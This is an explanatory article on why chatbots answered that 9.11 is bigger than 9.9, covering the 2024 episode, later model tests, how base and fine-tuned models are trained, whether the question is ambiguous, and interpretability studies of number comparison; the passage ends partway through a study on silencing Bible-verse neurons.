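# Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9? Ambiguous questions, clarifying questions, and base versus fine-tuned language models

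## The 9.11 and 9.9 question, and how chat models are made

In July 2024, many AI chatbots, including leading ones such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, wrongly answered 9.11 when asked "Which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9?" As decimal numbers, 9.9 is bigger, because it equals 9.90 and 90 hundredths are more than 11 hundredths. The error became a standard example of a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, failing at something schoolchildren learn. It also started an argument about whether the question has a single right answer. Outside arithmetic, people often write two whole numbers with a dot between them, and release 9.11 of a program comes after release 9.9. Some people therefore argue that the answer depends on what the numbers stand for, and that a good chatbot would ask.

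### The episode of July 2024

The 9.11 and 9.9 question grew out of a vote on *Singer 2024*, a singing competition on China's Hunan Television. Sun Nan took 13.8% of the online vote and ranked above Chanté Moore, who took 13.11%. Some viewers mocked the ranking, claiming that 13.11 was the larger number, and one commenter suggested asking an AI. According to The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models*, a reprint of a South China Morning Post report, chatbots gave mixed results when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Moonshot AI's Kimi and Baichuan's Baixiaoying got it wrong at first. Alibaba's Qwen ran Python code, Baidu's Ernie Bot reached the right answer in six steps, and ByteDance's Doubao treated the numbers as amounts of money and answered that US$9.90 is more than US$9.11.

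The original dispute was unambiguous because it compared vote shares, which the percent signs marked as quantities. Since 13.8% exceeds 13.11% by 0.69 of a percentage point, viewers who seriously thought Moore had won were mistaken. Any ambiguity came in later, when the percent signs were dropped. Bill Yuchen Lin, a researcher at the Allen Institute, and Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at the data company Scale AI, drew attention on X to the version with 9.9 and 9.11, and it went viral. GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a model from the French company Mistral all answered 9.11. Goodside commented that familiar faults such as bad arithmetic had become so rare that "the remaining errors are newly shocking to users".

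TechNode, relaying the Chinese outlet Yicai, reported that ChatGPT and Kimi answered correctly once users added "in terms of numerical value". This suggests that ambiguity may have caused their errors. However, Kimi and Baixiaoying also corrected themselves when a user led them through the problem step by step, which helps more with the working than with the meaning of the question. According to *Large Language Models Fail Basic Math*, an anonymous online report, Goodside specified "real numbers" and still got the wrong answer, while other users got the right one by reversing the order of the question. An anonymous report deserves little weight, but it is a reason to be cautious about treating the hint's success as evidence of ambiguity.

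The press reports also differ on Doubao, which TechNode lists among the confused chatbots. Both outlets may be right, because a chatbot normally picks its words partly at random and can give different answers to the same question.

### How current models answer

The leading models of late 2026 do not have this problem. The best dated evidence covers elementary tasks in general. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) started from widely shared social-media posts of chatbots failing at simple tasks like the 9.11 question. They wrote 544 new tasks in groups of four close variants, keeping only those that at least one model in a mid-2026 panel had failed. In November 2026, they reported how 18 current models did on six runs of each task. On the tasks from which they built the mathematical and algorithmic groups, the models were right 98% of the time on average.

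Under a stricter score, a group counts only if a model gets all four variants right on each of four tries. By that measure, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% in the mathematical category, Google's Gemini 4 Neon 97.5% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 83.3%. The small GPT-6 Luna scored 30.0%. Of all the wrong answers in the exam, 73% came from misperceiving an image.

In Opper's *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, an undated poll by a software vendor, four models from 2026 (GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3) correctly voted no. All four votes were also correct in Opper's *is 9.9 bigger than 9.12?*, although Grok 4.3 justified its vote by calling the first 9 after the point the hundredths digit (it is the tenths digit). Four models also voted correctly in Opper's *「9.8は9.11より小さい」は正しいですか?*, which asks in Japanese whether 9.8 is smaller than 9.11. Gemini 3.1 Pro added that 9.11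 can be the later software version, then answered for plain numbers. Because a yes-or-no vote doesn't let a model ask the user a question, the polls show that these models can make the comparison but give little evidence of what they would do in open conversation.

The change was already under way in 2025, but it was uneven. In July, Liang (2025) put the bare question to a set of models in *9.9 vs 9.11*, and all of them answered 9.9. A month later, the personal test log *Which one is larger?* (2025) recorded seven failures in ten single runs on 3.11 and 3.9, one of them by the newly released GPT-5 with its reasoning mode off. The log used new numbers because the original pair might by then have entered the training data. However, 3.9 and 3.11 are both Python releases, so they suggest version numbers more strongly than the original pair did. Small models also kept making the error. In *Tool-Augmented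 Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on training models to use tools, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still chose 9.11 over 9.8.

### Two explanations

One explanation of the 2024 answers is that the large language models (LLMs) could not compare numbers. The computer scientist Wu Yiquan of Zhejiang University told the South China Morning Post that "LLMs are bad at maths". In his view, they only predict answers from their training data, and some do well on maths tests because they have memorised similar questions. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, states the idea more precisely. A model with a sound grasp of numbers would turn each written numeral into an internal representation that preserves its size and its order relative to others. Ni treats ranking 9.11 above 9.9 as the textbook case of that mapping going wrong, and says state-of-the-art models still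 often make this mistake. That is out of date for the leading models of late 2026. Ni's broader claim does not depend on it, because Ni also found that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 differed widely in how long two decimals could be before accuracy at comparing them fell below 90%.

The rival explanation is that the question itself is at fault. Liang argues that a chatbot given the bare numbers is "forced to guess the context", and that someone who meant arithmetic will count a guess of software versions as an error. A *reading* is a way of understanding a question that determines the correct answer. 9.9 is bigger under the decimal reading, but 9.11 comes later under the component reading, which treats each numeral as a pair of whole numbers. Midway through the tests in the August 2025 log, GPT-5 with reasoning switched on gave the answer under both readings and asked which one the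 user meant, and the tester came round to the view that "the question was poorly designed".

Developers now advertise this behaviour. OpenAI writes that GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context and "asks focused questions" when the answer could change the outcome. OpenAI is describing its own product, but the description does show what it thinks customers want.

The ambiguity explanation combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false. The question might have two readings, but the models of 2024 might still have answered 9.11 simply because they compared the numbers incorrectly. Or the question might be technically ambiguous, but so obviously about decimals when an ordinary user asks it that a *clarifying question* (a reply that asks which reading the user intends) would only waste the user's time. Whether a model asks a clarifying question also depends heavily on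 how its developer trained it.

### From text to a base model

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokeniser cuts it into *tokens*, which can be whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or short strings of digits. Most developers build their list of tokens with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. The cuts therefore depend on frequency, not numerical value. According to Ni, 9.11 often becomes the three tokens "9", "." and "11", while 9.9 becomes "9", "." and "9". The model receives each token as an identification number unrelated to any quantity the token may express.

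Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token on its list: how likely is this one to come next? The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps,

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}),

where x₁ to x_T are the tokens in order. To produce text, software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The picking is where chance comes in.

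In *pretraining*, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and at each position compare its probabilities with the token that came next. The loss is −log P(actual next token), which is 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of one half and 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the average loss. Facts, grammar and some arithmetic all help with prediction, so the model learns a good deal of each.

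The result is a *base model*, a language model that has only been pretrained. It continues text, and its training never rewarded it for being helpful or for answering anyone. When it does answer a question, it does so because answers tend to follow questions in its training documents.

### From a base model to an assistant

*Fine-tuning* is everything developers do next to turn a base model into an assistant. The usual stages are below, though developers mix and repeat them.

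*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) continues training the model on example conversations that show the replies developers want. The arithmetic is the same as in pretraining, except that developers usually count the loss only on the reply's tokens. If the examples answer short factual questions directly, the model learns to answer directly. If some examples respond to unclear requests with clarifying questions, the model learns to ask them too, at least for requests that resemble the examples.

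*Preference optimisation* works from comparisons. The model produces two replies to the same message, and a person, or another model standing in for one, judges which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model that gives each reply a score r, such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

A reply that scores two points above its rival should therefore win about 88% of the time. The developers then adjust the language model so that its replies earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT version. Without that penalty, the model could end up producing odd text that happens to score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes against the model before DPO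 training. With either method, if the judges consistently prefer "9.9" to "Do you mean decimals or version numbers?", the model will learn to stop asking.

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces human preferences with an automatic check. Developers collect problems whose final answers a program can verify, such as sums with a known result or code that has to pass tests. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In the simplest version, a correct final answer earns a reward of 1, and anything else, including a clarifying question, earns 0. Developers rely heavily on RLVR to train models that write out long reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can matter a lot on elementary tasks. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score on the mathematical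 category fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. More reasoning does not always help, though. In Ni's tests on basic number tasks, Gemini 3 used about 21 times as many tokens per request on its high setting as on its minimal one. Its accuracy rose from 63.4% to 85.0% on numbers longer than the usual range but fell from 92.5% to 86.4% within that range.

### The chat template

A fine-tuned model still does nothing but predict the next token, so something has to tell it where the user's words end and its own reply begins. That is the job of the *chat template*, a fixed set of markers that software wraps around a user's message before the model receives it. The markers are usually special tokens that ordinary text does not contain. Users of a chatbot never see them. For the question of July 2024 the difference looks like this:

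| | Bare text | Inside a chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Before the question | Nothing | Often a system message with the developer's instructions, then a marker that opens the user's turn |
| The question | Which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9? | Which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9? |
| After the question | Nothing | A marker that closes the user's turn and another that opens the assistant's |
| What comes next | Whatever might follow in a document | The first token of a reply |

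Given only the bare text, a base model may well continue with "9.9". It may equally continue with a second quiz question, a set of multiple-choice options or a forum user's complaint about homework, since all of these follow such a sentence somewhere on the web. A fine-tuned model given the same text inside the template is trained to reply as the assistant.

Researchers can vary a model's training and its prompt format separately. They can give a fine-tuned model the bare text, and they can give a base model a prompt that imitates a conversation. If they compare a base model given bare text with a fine-tuned model given text in its chat template, both training and format differ, and they cannot tell from the replies alone which one is responsible for any difference.

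## What makes the question ambiguous

### Two ways to order the same numerals

Under the decimal reading, the digits after the point represent a fraction whose size depends partly on how many digits there are. If those digits form the whole number b and there are d of them, then a.b means a + b/10^d. So 9.11 is 9 + 11/100 and 9.9 is 9 + 9/10, which makes 9.9 bigger by 79/100.

Under the component reading, a reader compares the pairs (9, 11) and (9, 9) from left to right. The first parts are equal, so the reader compares the second parts, and 9.11 comes later because 11 is more than 9.

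The two rules can disagree only when the first parts are equal and the second parts have different numbers of digits. Suppose the second part is a single digit from 1 to 9 in one numeral and a two-digit number from 10 to 99 in the other. The component rule always puts the two-digit one later, but the decimal rule gives the opposite order in 360 of the 810 possible pairs. For 9.9, the rules give opposite orders in 80 of 90 pairs, because 9.9 is bigger as a decimal than everything from 9.10 to 9.89. The rules can also disagree about whether two numerals are equal, since 9.1 and 9.10 are the same as decimals but different under the component rule.

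### Where people use the component reading

Software versions are the best-known case. Under the Python Packaging User Guide's *Version specifiers*, tools that install Python software split a release number at its dots and compare the pieces as whole numbers from left to right, so 0.9.11 follows 0.9.10. SemVer's *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*, a convention for three-part version numbers, has the same rule and gives the sequence 1.9.0, 1.10.0, 1.11.0. The Debian operating system has used both of the disputed numbers. According to Debian's *News from 2019* (2019), version 9.9 came out on 27 April of that year, 9.10 on 7 September and 9.11 the next day. Debian 10 had already come out in July, so a version that is later in the numbering is not always the more recent release.

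Section numbers work the same way. The United States rules on emergency calls to 911 are in Part 9 of their volume. Counsel Stack's *911 Requirements* lists § 9.9 for definitions, § 9.10 for 911 service and § 9.11 for enhanced 911 service. Section 9.1, on the purpose of the rules, is a different section from § 9.10.

In the Bible, Matthew 9:11 comes two verses after Matthew 9:9. Most writers put a colon between chapter and verse, which prevents confusion with decimals, but some citation styles use a full stop.

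As a date, 9.11 is 9 November in countries that put the day first and 11 September in those that put the month first. The date 9.9 is 9 September in both, so 9.11 is later either way. However, comparing from left to right doesn't work in general for day-first dates, because the month has to be compared before the day. For example, 10.9 (10 September) comes before 9.11 (9 November).

Liang also cites the Dewey Decimal System, which libraries use to arrange books by subject, and wrongly claims that a book numbered 595.9 comes before one numbered 595.11. Dewey numbers are decimals, so 595.11 comes first.

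### Ambiguity, underspecification, vagueness and ignorance

A question can lack a clear answer for several reasons, and people often call all of them ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) uses the word more narrowly, for an expression with more than one meaning. "Bat" is ambiguous because it can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. "I am going to visit one of my sisters" is underspecified, because it has one clear meaning but leaves out which sister. A vague word has one meaning with unclear boundaries. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* gives the example of whether a man of 180 cm counts as tall. It also treats vagueness in words as a form of ambiguity, so the distinction between the two is disputed. In cases of ignorance, the question is clear but the person answering doesn't know the answer.

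All four can arise with the same two numerals:

| Problem | Example | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9? | Learning whether the user means decimals or components |
| Underspecification | Which Debian release should I install, 9.11 or 9.9? | Facts about the user's computer and needs |
| Vagueness | As decimals, is 9.9 much bigger than 9.11? | Agreeing on a cut-off for "much" |
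| Ignorance | Which Debian release fixed more bugs, 9.11 or 9.9? | Looking it up |

A clarifying question helps with the first two and sometimes the third. It doesn't help with ignorance, since the user presumably doesn't know the answer either.

Linguists have tests for ambiguity in the narrow sense, and the numerals largely pass them. One test is whether an apparent contradiction can be true. "That bank isn't a bank" can be true of a riverside, but "she is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" can't be true of anyone, even though an aunt can be a mother's sister or a father's sister. "9.10 is 9.1, but it isn't 9.1" can be true, because 9.10 and 9.1 are the same quantity but different software versions. Another test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Saul Kripke, is whether other languages use separate words for the supposed meanings. German makes a similar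 distinction in writing, with a comma in the decimal (9,11) and a dot in the version number (9.11). This is weaker evidence, since Croatian has separate words for a father's brother and a mother's brother, and nobody concludes that the English word "uncle" is ambiguous.

Programmers have run into the same ambiguity in YAML, a common format for settings files. In *The Python 3.1 problem*, the developer hugovk warned that if a programmer lists Python version 3.10 without quotation marks, YAML reads it as a decimal and drops the final zero. The testing software then looks for Python 3.1, which was released in 2009.

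### World ambiguity and model ambiguity

A language model may be able to answer only one reading of an ambiguous question. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates *world ambiguity* from *model ambiguity*. For example, "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has world ambiguity because the answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. It has no model ambiguity for a model whose training covered only the later film, because that model has only one valid answer to give.

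Formally, let x be the question and let p\*(y | x) be the true distribution over its correct answers y. World ambiguity is the size of the set

W(x) = {y : p\*(y | x) > 0},

and the question is ambiguous if that set has more than one member. Model ambiguity is the size of the smaller set

M(x) = {y in W(x) : p(y | x) > 0},

where p is the model's own distribution. Because a language model gives almost every string some tiny probability, "greater than 0" in practice means "not negligible".

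For "Which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9?", W(x) contains both numerals if the component reading is legitimate. To find M(x), Tang and colleagues give the model a version of the question that states one reading explicitly and check whether the model reliably returns the matching answer. On AmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous factual questions, larger models could give more of the valid answers, but even the strongest model they tested fell well short of giving all of them.

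Liang ran a rough version of this check in July 2025 by asking "which version is bigger: 9.9 or 9.11". Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 9.9 and justified it with decimal arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 9.11, but its explanation also treated the versions as decimals. This suggests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had only one usable answer, even though it must have seen many version numbers in training. This was a small, informal test of models that are now well out of date, but it shows that a model can have fewer usable answers than the question allows.

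The definition of M(x) has a weakness here because it depends only on answers. A model that answers 9.11 because it compares the decimals incorrectly gets the same credit as one that treats them as version numbers. Asking the clarified question helps distinguish the two, since a model that compares decimals incorrectly should also answer 9.11 when the user specifies decimals.

A model may also not separate the readings cleanly. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate how similar pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999 were. They compared the ratings with two measures of distance. One was numerical distance, on a scale that compresses large numbers. The other was the number of digits one must change, add or delete to turn one number into the other, so that 100 and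 200 are only one step apart. On average, numerical distance alone explained about 61% of the variation in the ratings, and digit edits alone about 21%. The figure for digit edits fell to 16% when the prompt labelled the numbers as integers and rose to 31% when it labelled them as text. Specifying the type helped, but the models still mixed the two. The experiment doesn't explain the answer 9.11, because treating digits as text is not the component reading, which compares whole numbers. But it weakens the assumption that a model first picks a reading and then applies it consistently.

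### What counts as a clarification

Tang and colleagues define a clarification as a rewritten question that makes one reading explicit and meets three conditions. *Uniqueness* means the rewritten question has exactly one correct answer. *Faithfulness* means this answer is also correct for the original question. *Answer equivalence* means two clarifications with the same answer count as the same. If every valid answer has at least one clarification, answers and groups of equivalent clarifications match one to one, so a model can go from answers to clarifications and back. CircleClar, their method for estimating which answers a model can give, uses this correspondence.

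"Which is bigger as a decimal, 9.11 or 9.9?" meets the first two conditions, but "Which version is later, 9.11 or 9.9?" can fail on uniqueness. According to Perl's *version*, the Perl programming language's older style of version number looks like a decimal, and software pads the digits after the point with zeros to make groups of three. In that style, 9.9 becomes 9.900 and 9.11 becomes 9.110, so 9.9 is the later version. Naming the software, as in "Which Debian release is later?", removes the doubt.

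Faithfulness rules out "What is 9.11 plus 9.9?", because its answer, 19.01, does not answer the original question. But it allows "Which is *smaller* as a decimal, 9.11 or 9.9?", because the answer is 9.11, which is also a valid answer to the original under the component reading. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a clarification could in theory meet their conditions and have an unrelated meaning, but say this doesn't happen in practice because their method generates each clarification from both the question and the answer. The condition is still unusually weak for a question with only two possible answers, since any question with one of those answers will pass. It would be sensible to also require that a clarification keep the original comparison and add only what the numerals stand for.

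Answer equivalence is the most useful of the three here. Debian releases, sections of a regulation, Bible verses and dates all give 9.11 as the answer, so for this question they form one group. To clarify what the user means, a chatbot only has to find out whether the numerals are decimals. The grouping depends on the question, however. If the question is which of the dates 10.9 and 9.10 is later, the answer is 9.10 when the day comes first (9 October versus 10 September) but 10.9 when the month comes first (October 9 versus September 10).

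### Is the bare question ambiguous in practice?

The word "bigger" suggests that 9.11 and 9.9 are decimals, because it normally compares quantities. People ask which release is newer or which section comes later, and most people would take a question about which of two sections is bigger to be about length. The numerals also lack the usual signs of version or section numbers, such as a "v", a section sign or the name of a program. Someone asking about software has a particular program in mind and will usually name it.

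A sentence can have a second meaning without leaving readers in any doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Someone is in a car accident every 10 seconds", which could mean that the same person keeps having accidents, though nobody takes it that way. The entry also quotes Kripke's complaint that positing ambiguities to escape trouble is "the lazy man's approach in philosophy". His criticism applies to anyone who finds a second reading only after a chatbot has given the wrong answer. But the component reading is not an invention, because programmers were numbering releases this way long before anyone asked a chatbot the question.

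Reading the numbers as separate components is most plausible when the wording or context suggests it. "Which is later, 9.11 or 9.9?" hardly makes sense for decimals. A user who has been discussing Python and then asks whether 3.11 is bigger than 3.9 probably means the releases. The word "bigger" favours decimals but doesn't settle the matter, because programmers also describe versions in terms of size. SemVer, for example, describes a program that needs a dependency "greater than or equal to 3.1.0 but less than 4.0.0".

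These considerations can be combined with Bayes' rule, under which the probability of a reading depends both on how common it is in the setting and on how likely someone who means it would be to use those words. Suppose that 10% of the people who ask a general chatbot to compare two such numerals have components in mind. Suppose also that 5% of them would write the bare "Which is bigger?", compared with 50% of those who mean decimals. The probability that a user who writes the bare question means components is then

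(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.50) ≈ 0.011,

or about 1%. If the same words come up in a conversation about Python releases, where perhaps 90% of such comparisons are about components, the probability rises to 47%. These inputs are invented, and different ones would give different results, but the setting can plainly turn a remote possibility into an even bet without changing a word of the question.

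The bare question has two possible readings in both settings, so its world ambiguity is 2 in both, even if one reading is much more likely than the other. Tang and colleagues propose that a model should decline to answer if it has no valid answer, answer if it has one, and ask for clarification if it has two or more. They acknowledge that their method ignores how likely each reading is. Under their rule, any model that can handle both decimals and versions would respond to the bare question by asking every time, even when 99 out of 100 users mean decimals. Whether it should ask depends on how likely each reading is and how much a wrong guess would harm the user.

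## Did the models adopt another reading or compare wrongly?

The question has a second reading, but the chatbots of 2024 may not have been using it. Suppose one model reads 9.11 and 9.9 as software releases, while another reads them as decimals but ranks .11 above .9. Both compare 11 with 9 as whole numbers, so both answer 9.11, and they will agree on every other pair of numerals too. We therefore can't tell from the wrong answers alone whether a model adopted the other reading or compared the decimals wrongly. Better evidence comes from its written working, its internal state, and how it behaves once the user says what the numerals stand for.

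### Four explanations and their predictions

If the ambiguity explanation is right, the model correctly applied the component reading for a user who meant decimals.

More simply, the model may have read the numerals as decimals but compared the digits after the point as if they were whole numbers.

Interference from other associations is harder to classify. The string 9.11 resembles the date of the September 11 attacks and the verse Matthew 9:11, and these associations might push a model towards answering 9.11 even if it never adopts a particular reading of the question.

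Finally, the answer may depend on the prompt format, such as a chat template or the letters "Q:" and "A:" around the question.

| Explanation | If the user adds "as decimals" | What else to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Component reading | The model answers 9.9 | It answers 9.11 for versions, and its working mentions releases, sections or dates |
| Faulty decimal rule | The model still answers 9.11 | Its working discusses decimals and contains a false step |
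| Interference | The answer improves if the added words weaken the association | Errors cluster on numerals with strong associations |
| Prompt format | The effect varies with the format | The same words get different answers in different formats |

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model. For example, a chat template might strengthen an association. Different chatbots may also have failed for different reasons. The hints users tried in July 2024 don't show which explanations are right, since some reportedly worked and others failed.

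### Errors in the written working

The clearest example of a faulty decimal rule comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the small model that chose 9.11 over 9.8 in *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization*. Before answering, it wrote out how to compare decimal numbers, noted that both whole-number parts were 9, and compared the decimal parts: "Since 11 is greater than 8, .11 is greater than .8." The model had adopted the decimal reading without any prompting. A clarifying question would not have helped, because the user's reply would only have confirmed that reading.

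A much smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, avoided the mistake when comparing 8.11 with 8.9 in an example from *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025). It rewrote 0.9 as 0.90 and correctly ranked it above 0.11. The extra zero gives both decimals the same number of digits, so even the faulty rule of comparing those digits as whole numbers gives the right order.

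A sample reply in *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model* (2025), a paper on models that grade other models' replies, also treats 9.11 and 9.9 as decimals and correctly states that 0.9 is greater than 0.11.

A model's written working does not always accurately show how it reached its answer, although Qwen's false step comes before its answer and leads directly to it. These are also single examples that researchers printed to illustrate other points, and none is known to come from GPT-4o or the other leading chatbots of July 2024.

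### The same error in children

Children make Qwen's mistake too. A child who has just learned decimals may say that 4.63 is bigger than 4.8 because 63 is more than 8. Teachers call this habit of applying what is true of whole numbers to numbers that work differently *whole-number bias*. It also affects fractions. *Sharing a unit, measuring a length* (2026), an analysis of a plan for teaching fractions from Grade 1 to Grade 8, describes the most common form, in which a child expects a larger denominator to make a larger fraction. Under the plan, pupils compare bars cut from the same unit length so they can see that a sixth is shorter than a third.

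A child who ranks 4.63 above 4.8 is reading both numbers as decimals, not as software releases, but comparing them by the wrong rule. The error can therefore be explained without an ambiguous question.

Some children do the opposite and pick the shorter decimal as the larger, reasoning that tenths are bigger than hundredths. They would get 9.9 and 9.11 right but wrongly rank 4.3 above 4.87. A correct answer on one pair is therefore weak evidence that a child or a model understands decimals.

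Comparing numbers part by part can give the right answer. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reviews experiments on how adults compare two-digit numbers, including a 2001 study by Nuerk, Weger and Willmes, who found that people process the tens and the units separately. This method works for whole numbers when they are lined up from the right, units under units, but digits after a decimal point have to be lined up from the left, tenths under tenths. Someone who lines up the 11 in 9.11 and the 9 in 9.9 from the right compares one ten and one unit with nine units, and wrongly concludes that 9.11 is bigger.

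### Is tokenisation to blame?

A popular explanation is that the tokeniser causes the error. Ni states this most directly, saying that the model compares the last token of each numeral, "11" and "9", and picks the numeral ending in "11". Ni also calls byte-pair encoding the most significant barrier to representing numbers faithfully.

The explanation is incomplete even in theory. A model has to learn from text that "11" is more than "9", and it could equally learn that "11" straight after a decimal point means eleven hundredths. The split into three tokens also suits version numbers. It makes the whole-number comparison easy but doesn't determine whether that comparison is the right one.

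The error also doesn't depend on having a token for "11". Qwen2.5's tokeniser cuts numbers into single digits, so the model that wrote "11 is greater than 8" had received two separate 1s. Llama 3 models have a token for every whole number up to 999. Ni says that digit-level schemes and fixed-length schemes like Llama 3's seem to give a robust benefit in comparing magnitudes, yet the two most detailed studies of the 9.8 and 9.11 error are of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Both studies changed the model's answers without changing how the numerals were split.

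Tokenisation probably does matter for some arithmetic. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) shows that GPT-4o receives 922,436.38 in groups of up to three digits, while Gemini 2.5 Pro receives it digit by digit. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that when leading models add long numbers, many of their errors come from shifting one number relative to the other. These errors often recur at regular intervals as the numbers get longer, as expected if boundaries between multi-digit tokens cause them. But 9.11 has only two digits after the point, so keeping track of position should be far easier.

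In Ni's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 accurately compared much longer decimals than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 could, and Ni takes this as support for the tokenisation account. These models differ in training data, size and much else besides their tokenisers, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. A convincing test would be to train otherwise identical models with different tokenisers and ask each whether 9.11 is bigger than 9.9.

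### Digits, strings and magnitudes

Researchers have also studied how language models represent numbers internally, usually by training a *probe*, a small statistical model that predicts some property, such as a number's size, from the language model's *hidden states*. These are the lists of values the language model computes for each token at each layer. If the probe predicts the property correctly on new examples, the hidden states contain information about it, though the language model may not use that information.

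Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, probed two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with whole numbers up to 2,000. Probes for the entire value were exactly right less than 1% of the time, while probes for the separate digits recovered all of them about 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral. Llama's tokeniser doesn't split numbers into single digits as Mistral's does, so the digit-by-digit representation isn't simply a product of tokenisation.

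The probes treat each digit t as a point on a circle,

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)),

like an hour on a clock with ten hours. Levy and Geva could therefore try to add 5 to a digit by moving it to the opposite side. They gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and flipped one digit in its hidden state, hoping for 325. The model produced exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, and something close to it about half the time. An equivalent edit based on the number's overall value succeeded less than 1% of the time. This suggests that the model uses the digit representation to some extent, though probably not on its own.

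Levy and Geva also had Llama 3 8B compare whole numbers that differed in a single digit, such as 121 and 171. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. A model comparing approximate sizes should have done much better when the numbers were hundreds apart.

A model can order 9.11 and 9.9 correctly by comparing digits, provided it starts with the first digit after the point, where 1 is less than 9. Representing numbers as digits instead of values makes it possible to get this wrong, but the model must also line up the digits wrongly. Levy and Geva did not test decimals, so their work doesn't show whether this happens.

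Marjieh and colleagues found that models mix numerical distance with similarity of spelling, and they controlled for tokenisation by using only single-token numbers. In a further test, they asked models to replace an unavailable chemical solution with the nearest available concentration. For a target of 785 parts per million, the choices might be 685, which differs in only one digit, and 791, which is far closer in value. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly chose the similar-looking number 37% of the time with three-digit numbers and 47% with five-digit ones. GPT-4o did so 0.02% and 0.41% of the time. The numbers in this task are clearly quantities, so Llama's errors show that a clear context doesn't always stop a model from treating numbers as strings. GPT-4o's near-perfect score shows that it is risky to explain the failures of leading chatbots from experiments on small models.

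Models can also hold the right information and still give the wrong answer. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked questions that mix two notations, such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" Seven small models answered correctly between 50% and 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe of the same models' hidden states identified the larger number more than 90% of the time. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model's answers were correct 55% of the time and the probe's were correct 95% of the time.

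Some of the errors came from copying the position of the correct answer in an example. Each prompt included one worked example in which the second number was correct, and Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number in the real question too. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the numbers in the example, Llama-2 switched to always choosing the first. Someone who saw only a few of Llama-2's answers might have wrongly concluded that it had interpreted the question differently or compared the numbers using a faulty rule.

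Yuchi and colleagues report that models compared numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy. This doesn't rule out the 9.11 error, because the researchers generated their decimals from whole numbers of two to nine digits. Two such decimals rarely have the same whole-number part, so the digits after the point would seldom have determined which was larger.

Their work does help explain why 9.11 and 9.9 are a hard pair. Probes that estimated each number's size separately compared two numbers no better than chance when the base-2 logarithm of their ratio was below 0.2. For 9.9 and 9.11, it is about 0.12. If the comparison works similarly for plain decimals, a rough estimate of size would not be enough, and the model would have to rely on the digits. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) also found that accuracy fell as two measurements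 got closer.

Another result in that paper is mild evidence against a general whole-number rule. Removing trailing zeros from decimals changed only 1.7% of the model's decisions in the examples examined. Under the faulty rule, shortening 9.900 to 9.9 changes the compared value from 900 to 9, which can reverse the ranking. But this would matter only in pairs with the same whole-number part, which may have been rare.

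### Silencing Bible-verse neurons

*Monitor* (October 2024), by Meng, Huang and colleagues at the non-profit research lab Transluce, is the first of the two detailed studies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It presents a tool that shows which neurons are most active while a model processes a prompt and lets the user silence them. A neuron is a single unit of the network, and its activity depends on the text. Some of the neurons active on the question about 9.8 and 9.11 normally respond to Bible verses, and in the Bible 9:11 comes after 9:8.

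The Transluce team then gave the model 1,280 comparisons, and it got 55% right. When they silenced 500 Bible-verse neurons, it got about 76% right, an improvement far too large to be chance. As a control, they silenced random neurons instead, which left it at 54% to 57%.

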